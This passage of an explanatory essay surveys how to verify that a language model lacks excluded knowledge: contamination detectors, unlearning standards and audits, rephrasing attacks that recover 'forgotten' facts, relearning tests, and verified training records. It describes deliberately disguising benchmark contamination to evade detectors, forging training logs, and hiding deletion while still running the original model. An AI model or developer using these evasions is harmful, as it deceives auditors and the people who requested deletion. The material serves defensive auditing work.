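| Research papers | Older and newer papers | 0.924, 0.903 | 0.644, 0.575 |

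Active reconstruction outperformed Min-K% in every comparison, and its performance fell only slightly when the texts were paraphrased. But its best result comes from comparing older research papers with newer ones, so the date problem may apply here too. A model may continue the older papers more accurately because its training data covered their subjects, even if it didn't include those particular papers.

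The Olympiad problems avoid this, because the researchers split them at random and trained the model on one half. On these problems, active reconstruction had an AUC of 0.705. A simpler method, which compares the model's predictions with those of a related model not trained on the problems, did about as well on the original wording, at 0.703. On paraphrases, the simpler method fell to 0.601 and active reconstruction only to 0.685, so the new method's main advantage in this test is with reworded text.

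Yin and colleagues also tried to identify the data used to distil a student model. The student trained on step-by-step solutions from either DeepSeek-R1 or Gemini 2.0 Flash. Active reconstruction distinguished those solutions from the other teacher's solutions to the same problems, with an AUC of 0.984 for DeepSeek-R1 and 0.852 for Gemini. The method might score as well on a student that had only picked up its teacher's style, so the result is better evidence that it can identify the teacher than that it can identify a particular text.

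### How the traces disappear

Most detectors check whether a model has memorized particular wording, so paraphrasing makes them less accurate. In *Detecting Pretraining Data in Large Language Models from a Free-Energy Perspective* (2026), paraphrasing the shortest passages lowered the Min-K% detector's average score over five models from 62.3 to 58.1, where guessing would score 50. Dekoninck and colleagues showed that a developer who deliberately disguises contamination can evade every detector they tested and still raise test scores by up to 15%.

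Distillation can pass on excluded knowledge without leaving the excluded material in the student model's training data. Mansurov and colleagues trained student models whose benchmark scores were inflated because their teacher had been contaminated with test data. Even a perfect membership test would find no test data in what the students were trained on.

Later training can also hide contamination even when no one intends to deceive. Wang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *On The Fragility of Benchmark Contamination Detection in Reasoning Models*, fine-tuned a Qwen model with 7 billion weights on worked solutions to half the questions from six tests. Its average score was 47.2%, compared with 38.4% for a model fine-tuned only on other material. Three simple detectors, including Min-K%, could partly distinguish the leaked questions from the rest, with an average AUC of 0.73.

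The researchers then gave the model a short run of reinforcement learning on clean questions. The average AUC of the three detectors fell to 0.58, but the contaminated model still scored 45.6%, compared with 40.5% for an uncontaminated model given the same kind of training. It had kept about 5 points of its advantage, although the contamination was now much harder to detect. More fine-tuning on clean solutions did not hide the contamination, so the model had not simply forgotten the questions.

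Wang and colleagues traced the effect to clipping, a common rule in reinforcement learning that limits how much the model can change in one update. The AUC of a detector based on the model's loss fell by 0.142 with clipping but only 0.022 without it. They argue that clipping reduces the influence of unusual solutions, which are more common on unleaked questions. The model then becomes more confident on those questions, which closes the gap the detector relies on.

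Detection was even harder when the leak came at the end of training. The researchers took models that could already reason well and fine-tuned them on test questions with worked solutions. One model's average score rose from 48.4% to 60.1%, yet most of the ten detectors did little better than guessing. As in the experiments by Spiesberger and colleagues, the leak also affected the rest of the test. The model became more confident on similar questions it had not seen, which left little difference between seen and unseen questions for a detector to find.

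Test questions can also leak into reinforcement learning itself, where the model trains on rewards for its own answers and not on a fixed text. Tao, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting Data Contamination from Reinforcement Learning Post-training for Large Language Models*, found that existing detectors were close to guessing in this case. They propose asking the model to solve a problem, showing it its solution and asking for a different one. For each token, they compute the entropy

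H = −Σ p(v) · log p(v)

where the sum covers every possible next token v. Entropy is low when the model is nearly certain what comes next. If the pattern of high and low entropy is much the same in both solutions, the model may be stuck on a path that earned rewards in training. This improved the AUC by up to 30% over earlier methods. It still requires access to the model's probabilities, and a clean model might also repeat itself on a problem with only one obvious solution.

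### Why finding nothing proves little

How much a negative result should reassure anyone depends on how often the test would have caught real contamination. Suppose there is a 50% chance that a model trained on a certain test, and that a detector catches 20% of contaminated models and wrongly flags 5% of clean ones. If it finds nothing, the probability of contamination is

(0.5 × 0.8) / (0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.95) ≈ 46%

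The negative result has barely changed the odds. If the detector caught 95% of contaminated models, the same calculation would give 5%.

How often contamination is caught also depends on its kind. The ordering test would almost certainly detect fifty copies of a suitable file, but it would probably miss a single copy, and it isn't designed to find paraphrases. Many detectors rely on the same gap in probability and fail together when that gap disappears, so running several of them helps less than running independent ones would.

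Researchers can measure a detector's catch rate by planting known texts in a model's training data and seeing how many copies the detector needs. Oren and colleagues did this, so they could conclude that most of the test sets had probably not appeared more than 2 to 10 times in the public models' training data. Only the developer can plant texts in a commercial model's training data. An outsider has to assume that a detector tested on a smaller model works equally well on the commercial model, even after that model has had months of further training.

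## What verifying genuine exclusion would require

The claim that a model lacks some knowledge can mean three things, and a developer needs different evidence to prove each one. The knowledge might be, for example, the invented fact that Dorvash is the capital of Quellin. To prove that this fact was not in the training data, the developer would need a complete and trustworthy record of everything the model trained on, including text from other models, and a search that could find the fact in any wording. To prove that the fact is not in the weights, the developer would have to show that the model is no different from one that never trained on it. To prove that the system cannot obtain the fact, the developer would have to test the model with every tool and document it can reach, and then keep those conditions from changing.

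### The formal standard

The claim about the weights has a precise definition. Training involves chance, since the starting weights and the order of the texts are usually random, so the same data produces a slightly different model each time. The definition therefore compares the range of models that two procedures could produce. In the version given by Sarmasarkar, Koloskova and Koyejo (2026), in *Auditing of Unlearning Algorithms*, an unlearning method meets the standard if, for every forget set and every set S of possible models,

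Pr[U ∈ S] ≤ e^ε · Pr[R ∈ S] + δ

Pr[R ∈ S] ≤ e^ε · Pr[U ∈ S] + δ

Here U is a model trained on everything that then unlearned the forget set, and R is a reference model trained on the retain set alone. S is any property a model can have, such as completing "The capital of Quellin is" with "Dorvash". The number ε limits how many times more probable the property can be in one kind of model than in the other, and δ is a small extra allowance. If both are zero, the two procedures produce the same models with the same probabilities.

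Suppose 2% of retrained models would name Dorvash by guessing. With ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.001, at most 2.3% of unlearned models may do so. With ε = 3 and the same δ, the limit is 40%, which is a very weak guarantee.

The definition requires removal but doesn't require the resulting model to be useful. Sarmasarkar and colleagues allow R to come from any procedure that uses only the retain set, so a method that always returned the same useless model would meet the definition.

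A developer could try to meet the standard with a mathematical proof or with experiments. Most existing proofs assume a convex loss, which has no separate low points for training to settle in. The loss of a large neural network isn't convex, and Sarmasarkar and colleagues know of only a handful of methods whose guarantees don't need that assumption.

Experiments would need many unlearned models and many retrained ones, because a single model provides little evidence about a range of models. Training one of O'Brien and colleagues' 6.9-billion-weight models took about 15,600 GPU hours, or five days on 128 H100 chips. That is about $62,500 at $4 per GPU hour, the rate Maiwald and colleagues assumed. Comparing 100 unlearned models with 100 retrained ones would cost about $12.5 million, because each unlearned model also needs its own full training run. The leading models are far larger, and their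 developers would struggle to justify even one retraining run.

Sarmasarkar and colleagues built an audit for smaller models that needs less computation. They set aside several batches of data, trained a model on the retain set and a random half of the batches, and then made it unlearn that half. An auditor who knew the starting weights and the order of the data guessed which batches the model had unlearned and which it had never seen, and could abstain when unsure. After perfect unlearning, the guesses would be right half the time. Higher accuracy over repeated runs gives a lower bound on ε.

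They tested the audit on an image classification task and on text by Shakespeare. Unlearning methods with mathematical guarantees produced very small lower bounds on ε. Methods without them, including gradient ascent on the forget set and further training on the retain set, often produced bounds above 50 or 60. At ε = 50, a property could be about 5 × 10²¹ times as probable in one kind of model as in the other, so the standard would rule out almost nothing. A large bound can refute a claim of removal. A small bound is weaker evidence and cannot confirm the claim, because a better auditor might have found a larger one.

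### What removal would not settle

Even a model that met the standard perfectly could produce the excluded content. Bogen and colleagues note that a developer can delete every page containing a phone number and retrain, and the model may still generate the number from patterns it learned from other numbers. In their more worrying example, a model has never trained on a certain person's records but has trained on those of many similar people. If a user supplies the person's address and demographic details, the model may correctly infer something private about that person's health.

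They also describe CommonCanvas, an image generator trained without unlicensed copyrighted pictures of Mickey Mouse. He appeared in the training data only in personal photographs, yet the model could still generate images that resembled him. A stricter developer could have removed the photographs too, but would then have had to decide whether to remove pictures of mouse costumes and other cartoon mice. How good a retrained model is as a reference therefore depends on which data the developer chose to include in the forget set.

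Software that blocks pictures of Spiderman has to recognise him, so a system that blocks them successfully probably contains a program that learned what he looks like. This can be acceptable if the aim is to control what users receive, but it would not satisfy a law that required the developer to remove the pictures from the training data.

### How much questioning can show

Most developers test exclusion by asking the model questions, and the result can depend heavily on how they ask. Gupta, Surisetty and colleagues (2026), at Microsoft and the University of Massachusetts Amherst, studied this in *Can LLMs Truly Forget?* Microsoft announced the study in a November 2026 blog post, *Forgotten, or just hidden?* The researchers fine-tuned a 3-billion-weight version of Llama 3.2 on TOFU's questions about invented authors, then made it unlearn the 40 questions about two of those authors.

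The researchers tested four unlearning methods. NPO and RMU appeared earlier, SimNPO is a simplified version of NPO, and AltPO also trains the model to give plausible alternative answers. The usual measure, forget quality, compares how the model behaves on the forgotten questions with how a reference model that never trained on them behaves. It runs from 0 to 1, and a high score means the two are hard to tell apart. The researchers then had a second language model rephrase the same questions in many ways, retrying when an attempt failed, and measured how often the answers leaked the forgotten facts.

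| Method | Forget quality | Answers that leaked |
|---|---|---|
| NPO | 0.919 | 72.8% |
| SimNPO | 0.999 | 74.7% |
| AltPO | 0.919 | 75.3% |
| RMU | 0.765 | 84.3% |
| No unlearning | – | 87.5% |

SimNPO's near-perfect forget quality evidently did not mean that the facts were gone. TOFU computes this score as the p-value of a statistical test, so 0.999 means only that the test found no difference between the two models. With 40 questions, such a test can easily miss a difference.

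The leak rates also have weaknesses. A language model judge scored the answers from 0 to 1, and Gupta and colleagues counted any score above 0.2 as a leak. A person checked ten of these decisions and found three wrong. In one, the unlearned model said an author's parents were an architect and a journalist when they were a florist and a game developer, yet the judge scored the answer 0.739.

The study also lacks a leak rate for a model never trained on the facts. The paper's main example of a recovered fact is that the author Basil Mahfouz Al-Kuwaiti was born in Kuwait City, which anyone might guess from his name. Other answers are hard to explain as guesses. One model said that he had won the Prix Goncourt, and another reproduced almost word for word a sentence about how a different author's parents had influenced his style. The knowledge was clearly still in the models, but the share of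 leaks that came from it could be well below 70%.

A tester who had tried only some kinds of question would have reached a different conclusion. When Gupta and colleagues translated the plain questions into seven languages, they counted only 33 of 1,116 answers (2.95%) as leaks. This does not show that translation is safe, because they counted these answers as leaks when enough words matched the reference answer, and a correct answer in Arabic or Hindi script would share no words with an English reference. They found no leaks in Arabic, Hindi or Japanese. Leaks also occurred on different questions for different methods, so a set of questions that exposes one method's failures may miss another's.

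### Correct answers without knowledge

Multiple-choice tests don't need a judge, but a model can often pick the right option without knowing the subject. For example, O'Brien and colleagues got 46% on WMDP's biology questions by always choosing the longest answer, and *Applying sparse autoencoders to unlearn knowledge in language models* (2024) reported a similar figure of 42%. The paper also found that options such as "All of the above" are usually correct in this test, and that a small model called Gemma kept choosing "All of the above" even when it was listed first.

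To find guessable questions, O'Brien and colleagues gave three models only the answer choices. The models scored between 50% and 55%, compared with 25% for random guessing. All three were right on 405 of the 1,273 questions. The table shows how the researchers' own models did on those 405 questions and on the other 868.

| Model | All questions | The 405 guessable ones | The other 868 |
|---|---|---|---|
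| Unfiltered | 52.8% | 73.3% | 43.2% |
| Strictest filter | 39.9% | 49.1% | 34.7% |

The filtered model's score of 39.9% would look like partial knowledge if compared with 25%. The score falls to 34.7% when the guessable questions are removed, and some of what remains may come from subtler clues.

Test-taking shortcuts can also make suppressed knowledge seem to return. *Collapse of Irrelevant Representations (CIR) Ensures Robust and Non-Disruptive LLM Unlearning* (2025) examined 28 cybersecurity questions from WMDP after an attempt to reverse unlearning. Accuracy rose on 21 of them, and the right answer was the longest option in 52% of those, compared with 14% of the other seven. The sample is tiny, but the retrained model may have regained a tendency to choose long, specific answers as well as some knowledge of cybersecurity. A tester can check for this by having the model answer in its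 own words and by running the same test on a model that never learned the subject.

### The most that a clean result can prove

Suppose a tester asks 1,000 questions and finds no leaks. If the true chance of a leak is p, the chance of getting no leaks in n independent questions is (1 − p)^n. The largest p that is still compatible with the result at 95% confidence satisfies

(1 − p)^n = 0.05

For small p, the solution is close to 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. With 1,000 questions, the leak rate could be as high as 0.3%, and with 10,000, as high as 0.03%. If users ask a million such questions a day, a rate of 0.3% means 3,000 leaks a day. At that rate, someone who asked another 1,000 questions would have a 95% chance of getting at least one leak.

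The bound also assumes that the judge catches every leak. If it catches only 70%, the bound rises to 3/(0.7n), or about 0.43% for 1,000 questions.

Independent questions are hard to produce. A thousand rewordings of 40 questions may behave more like 40 questions than 1,000, and a clean result on 40 questions allows a leak rate of up to 7.2%. More importantly, the bound applies only to the kind of question the tester sampled. In the Microsoft study, a tester who asked only questions translated into Japanese would have found no leaks and calculated a low limit for Japanese questions, while the same models leaked constantly in English. A person trying to extract knowledge will look for the kinds of question that work, so the leak rate for ordinary users is a poor guide to what that person can get.

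### Looking inside the model

*Auditing Language Model Unlearning via Information Decomposition* (2026) ranks tests by how much assurance they give, with questioning the model at the bottom. Access to a model's internal activity allows a stronger test, because knowledge may be present there even if it never appears in the model's output. Shone and Dunlap's neuron study is one example.

One common tool is a linear probe, a simple classifier trained to read specific information from the model's hidden states. A probe can miss information that is stored in a form it can't read. *Do LLMs Really Forget?* (2026) instead trained a decoder to write out text from the hidden states. For almost all the unlearning methods it tested on the TOFU benchmark, the hidden states revealed more of the forgotten information than the model's own answers did. The unlearning method RMU had done well in an earlier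 study that used linear probes, but the decoder found more leakage.

A more powerful decoder needs a stricter control because it might write a plausible answer from its own knowledge, or from clues in the question, and testers would wrongly attribute that answer to the model under test. Running the same decoder on a model that never trained on the forget set would show how often this happens.

### Comparing how fast two models relearn

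A developer can also look for hidden knowledge by trying to teach it again. The tester takes the candidate, which is supposed to lack the knowledge, and a reference model that never trained on it. Both train on the same texts in the same order with the same settings, and the tester measures their scores at regular intervals. One way to compare the two curves is

speed-up = (training the reference needs to reach a given score) / (training the candidate needs)

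If the reference needs 2,000 steps and the candidate 200, the speed-up is 10. The candidate has probably kept traces of the knowledge, and the training has brought them back. Testing on unrelated facts, as Deeb and Roger do, makes this conclusion firmer, because a reference model should hardly improve on questions about facts that the new texts neither state nor imply.

A gap between the curves can have other causes. The candidate may learn faster in general, perhaps because it trained for longer or on better data. To check, the tester can teach both models an invented subject. If the candidate learns that ten times as fast too, the speed-up is not specific to the excluded subject. The tester should also repeat each run with different random settings, since two copies of the same model can learn at somewhat different rates.

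Equal curves are weaker evidence. They show that the candidate had no detectable advantage with the texts, settings and amount of training used. Different training might still revive some of the excluded knowledge. A method can also make a model hard to train without removing any knowledge. Until someone found settings that worked, as Deeb and Roger did with RepNoise, the model's curve would resemble that of a model without the knowledge. A candidate that learns more slowly than the reference is suspect, because a model that merely lacked the knowledge should learn it at about the same speed.

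*On the Recoverability of Private Information Unlearning in Large Language Models* (2026) proposes a simpler measure that needs no reference model. It is

Δ = α − β

where α is the model's loss on the forgotten data before an attempt at recovery and β is the loss afterwards. The result is a lower bound on how much someone could recover, because a better attempt might lower the loss further. Without a reference model, though, it is unclear how much of the fall an ignorant model would also show. The paper leaves out unlearning methods that only add instructions or change how the software picks words. Anyone with access to the weights can ignore those additions, and the original knowledge is still there.

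O'Brien and colleagues came close to a full comparison at a realistic size when they fine-tuned filtered and suppressed models on the same biology papers. Their filtered model is a good reference only to the extent that the filter worked, but training one reference model costs much less than training a hundred. At the scale of today's leading models, even one may be too expensive.

A developer could avoid that expense by making the comparison within a single model. It would invent 200 facts and add a random half of them to the pretraining data. After applying the unlearning method to that half, it would teach the model some facts from each half and test it on the rest. Any difference in scores between the halves would have to come from the original training, because the developer chose at random which facts to include. This test borrows its design from the audit by Sarmasarkar and colleagues.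 However, an unlearning method may remove a hundred invented facts more easily than a real subject that is entangled with the rest of the model's knowledge. The developer would also have to plan the test before pretraining, because Deeb and Roger found that facts added later by fine-tuning are easier to remove.

### Why the final weights cannot prove their own history

All these tests examine the finished model. *On the Necessity of Auditable Algorithmic Definitions for Machine Unlearning* (Thudi, Jia and colleagues, 2021) argues that no such test can prove that a particular record was left out of training, because different data can produce the same weights.

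Their argument starts from how training uses data. At each step, the algorithm takes a small batch of examples, works out how each one would change the weights, and applies the average:

new weights = old weights − η · (g₁ + … + g_b) / b

Here g₁ to g_b are the gradients for the b examples in the batch, and η sets the step size. For example, a model might have a single weight and a batch of two examples, one of them Ana's medical record. If her record's gradient is 2 and the other example's is 4, the average is 3. Two other people's records with gradients of 1 and 5 have the same average, so they would move the weight by the same amount. A developer who had used Ana's record could list those two records in the training log in place of the real batch, and the log would still lead to the same model.

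Thudi and colleagues use "forging" to mean replacing a training batch with a different one that changes the model's weights in nearly the same way. They tried it on a small network that recognises handwritten digits. For a training step that had used a certain image, they drew many random batches without that image and kept the one whose effect came closest to the original. With batches of 1,000 images, the resulting weights differed from the real ones by about one part in a million on their distance measure. Larger batches made forging much easier because averages over many examples vary less.

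This is a problem for definitions that call a model unlearned if the retain set could have produced its weights. If the log can be forged, the original model already qualifies, and the developer doesn't have to do anything. The (ε, δ) standard is less exposed because it concerns how probable each outcome is, not just whether it is possible. But an outsider sees only one model and has to trust the developer's account of how it was made. Thudi and colleagues conclude that unlearning is a property of the procedure, and that an auditor has to check that the developer followed it.

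The experiment covers single training steps of a small network on images that look much alike. Ordinary web pages with the same effect as thousands of virology papers would probably be much harder to find, and other tests would also show that a model had learned virology. Forging matters most when the forget set is small, as when one person asks for their data to be deleted.

### Verified training records

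*Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud, 2023) describes a way to audit how a model was trained. The developer gives an auditor the training data, the code and checkpoints, which are copies of the model saved at intervals during training. The auditor checks whether the data could have produced that series of checkpoints.

Forging is much harder if the developer has to compute a hash of the whole dataset before training and use it to set both the starting weights and the order of the texts. A hash is a short code that changes completely if a single character of the data changes. If the developer later replaces Ana's record with someone else's, the hash changes, and the saved checkpoints no longer match the starting weights and text order it sets.

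To see whether the checkpoints do fit, the auditor uses the fact that a model predicts a text unusually well just after training on it. The measure is

memorisation = (average loss on held-out texts) − (loss on this text)

It peaks at the first checkpoint after the model trained on the text and then fades. If the developer claims that the model trained on a text between the fourth and fifth checkpoints, the peak should be at the fifth. The peaks show up even when the auditor samples only 1% of the data. Together, the new checks add about 1.3% to the cost of training, or about $800 for a model like that of O'Brien and colleagues.

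This check can't find texts that the developer left out of the record, because the auditor doesn't know what to look for. To find them, the auditor has to repeat part of the training and see whether it produces the same checkpoint. In tests on GPT-2, Choi and colleagues secretly added 5% computer code to the data between two checkpoints, and repeating the training exposed it. But it is hard to know which parts to repeat. Suppose a run has 100 checkpoints and the auditor repeats 20 of the intervals between them, chosen at random. If the developer added hidden data to ten intervals, the auditor has about a 90% chance of repeating at least one of them. If the developer added it to only one, the chance is 20%. A large addition would also move the weights unusually far, which would alert the auditor, but a modest one in a few places could go undetected.

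Choi and colleagues therefore say that their method cannot yet detect copyright violations, which may involve only a handful of texts. Nor does it cover reinforcement learning, where the model generates its own material during training, so nobody can fix the data in advance. The auditor also needs suitable hardware and access to data that companies guard closely. Even with a perfect record of the training texts, someone still has to search them for paraphrases of the excluded fact and for combinations of other facts that imply it.

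Cryptography could in principle remove the need to trust either side. The developer would publish a code that commits it to a dataset, then produce a mathematical proof that training on that dataset gave the model's weights. An auditor could check the proof without seeing the data. Thudi and colleagues consider this kind of verifiable computation a promising direction. The obstacle is the amount of computation needed to produce the proof. In 2023, Choi and colleagues called the available methods "impractically slow" for training. Even if a proof made computing only 100 times as expensive, the $62,500 run would cost more than $6 million.

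Hardware attestation replaces the mathematical proof with a signature. A secure chip records which program it ran and on which data, then signs the record with a key that the developer cannot read. This should take much less computation than a cryptographic proof, since the chip does the training in the ordinary way. But the auditor has to trust the chip's maker and be sure that no one has tampered with the hardware, and the developer has to run all of the training on such chips. Both approaches establish only that the developer used the dataset it committed to, so either could succeed even if a filter had left fifty copies of a fact in that dataset.

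### Evidence for the person who asked

Someone who asks a company to delete their data usually gets no evidence that it has done so. Tiwary, Srivastava and Prathosh (2026), in *Widen the Gap, Hide the Gap*, propose that the company should be able to show a measurable change. For each answer, they compute

G = average over tokens of (log p_before − log p_after)

where p_before and p_after are the probabilities of a token before and after unlearning. G should be high for the person's data and near zero for everyone else's. They tested eleven unlearning methods on this measure, on forgetting, on keeping other knowledge and on hiding which data had been deleted. None did well on all four.

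Their remedy trains the model to increase G directly on the deleted data. At their target of 6, the original model gives a typical token about 400 times the probability that the retrained model does. But a high G shows only that the probabilities fell, and a model can lower a text's probability while keeping what it learned from that text.

The second part of their method makes it less convincing proof of deletion. The system that users talk to still drafts answers with the original model and discards drafts with a high G. This hides the deletion well and keeps the answers fluent, but the model trained on the person's data is still running. In Bogen and colleagues' terms, the company has suppressed the output without removing anything.

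People can also collect evidence themselves by adding distinctive marked data before they request deletion, then checking whether the model still reacts to it. Sarmasarkar and colleagues cite work showing that a dishonest company can defeat such checks.

### A graded checklist

The table grades the main kinds of evidence by how easily a model could pass when the claim is false. Grade 1 tests are easy to pass, grade 2 tests would expose many failures, and grade 3 tests would be hard to pass by accident. The routes are the ways excluded knowledge can return.

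| Grade | Evidence | Routes it covers | What it could miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The developer's description of its filter or unlearning method | None by itself | Mistakes and false statements |
| 1 | A low score on one multiple-choice test | Missed copies, in part | Knowledge that appears in another format |
| 2 | Varied questions, including ones that need deduction, with a reference model's score and a bound on the leak rate | Missed copies, inference, distillation and synthetic data | Kinds of question that nobody tried |
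| 2 | A search of all the training text, with a catch rate measured on planted paraphrases | Missed copies and synthetic data | Facts that the texts only imply |
| 2 | A record of every model that wrote or scored training text | Distillation and synthetic data | What those models had learned |
| 2 | Tests of internal activity and of compressed copies | Relearning | Knowledge in a form the test can't read |
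| 2 | Tests of the whole system with its tools and stored notes, checked against access logs | Search, retrieval and memory | Later changes to the tools or the web |
| 3 | A relearning comparison with a reference model | Relearning | Recovery by a different kind of training |
| 3 | Fine-tuning on the excluded subject by a well-equipped outside team | Training on the missing subject | Better data or methods than the team had |
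| 3 | A training record with the data order fixed in advance, which an outsider has verified and searched | Missed copies, distillation and synthetic data | Small hidden additions |

Strong evidence about one route does not make up for weak evidence about another, because a system with a verified training record may still be able to look the answer up, and a system with no outside access may still have the answer in its weights. Which rows matter depends on the purpose. For one person's deletion request, the training record matters most, and the model's ability to learn the subject again hardly matters. For a test of reasoning, the developer needs to search for paraphrases and control what the model can look up.

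An open-weight model that is supposed to lack dangerous knowledge needs almost every check in the table. One of these, fine-tuning by an outside team, can never produce a guarantee. It measures how much text, skill and money that team needed to teach the model the missing subject. The developer can publish the result as an estimate of what an attacker would need, but anyone with better data may be able to do it with less.
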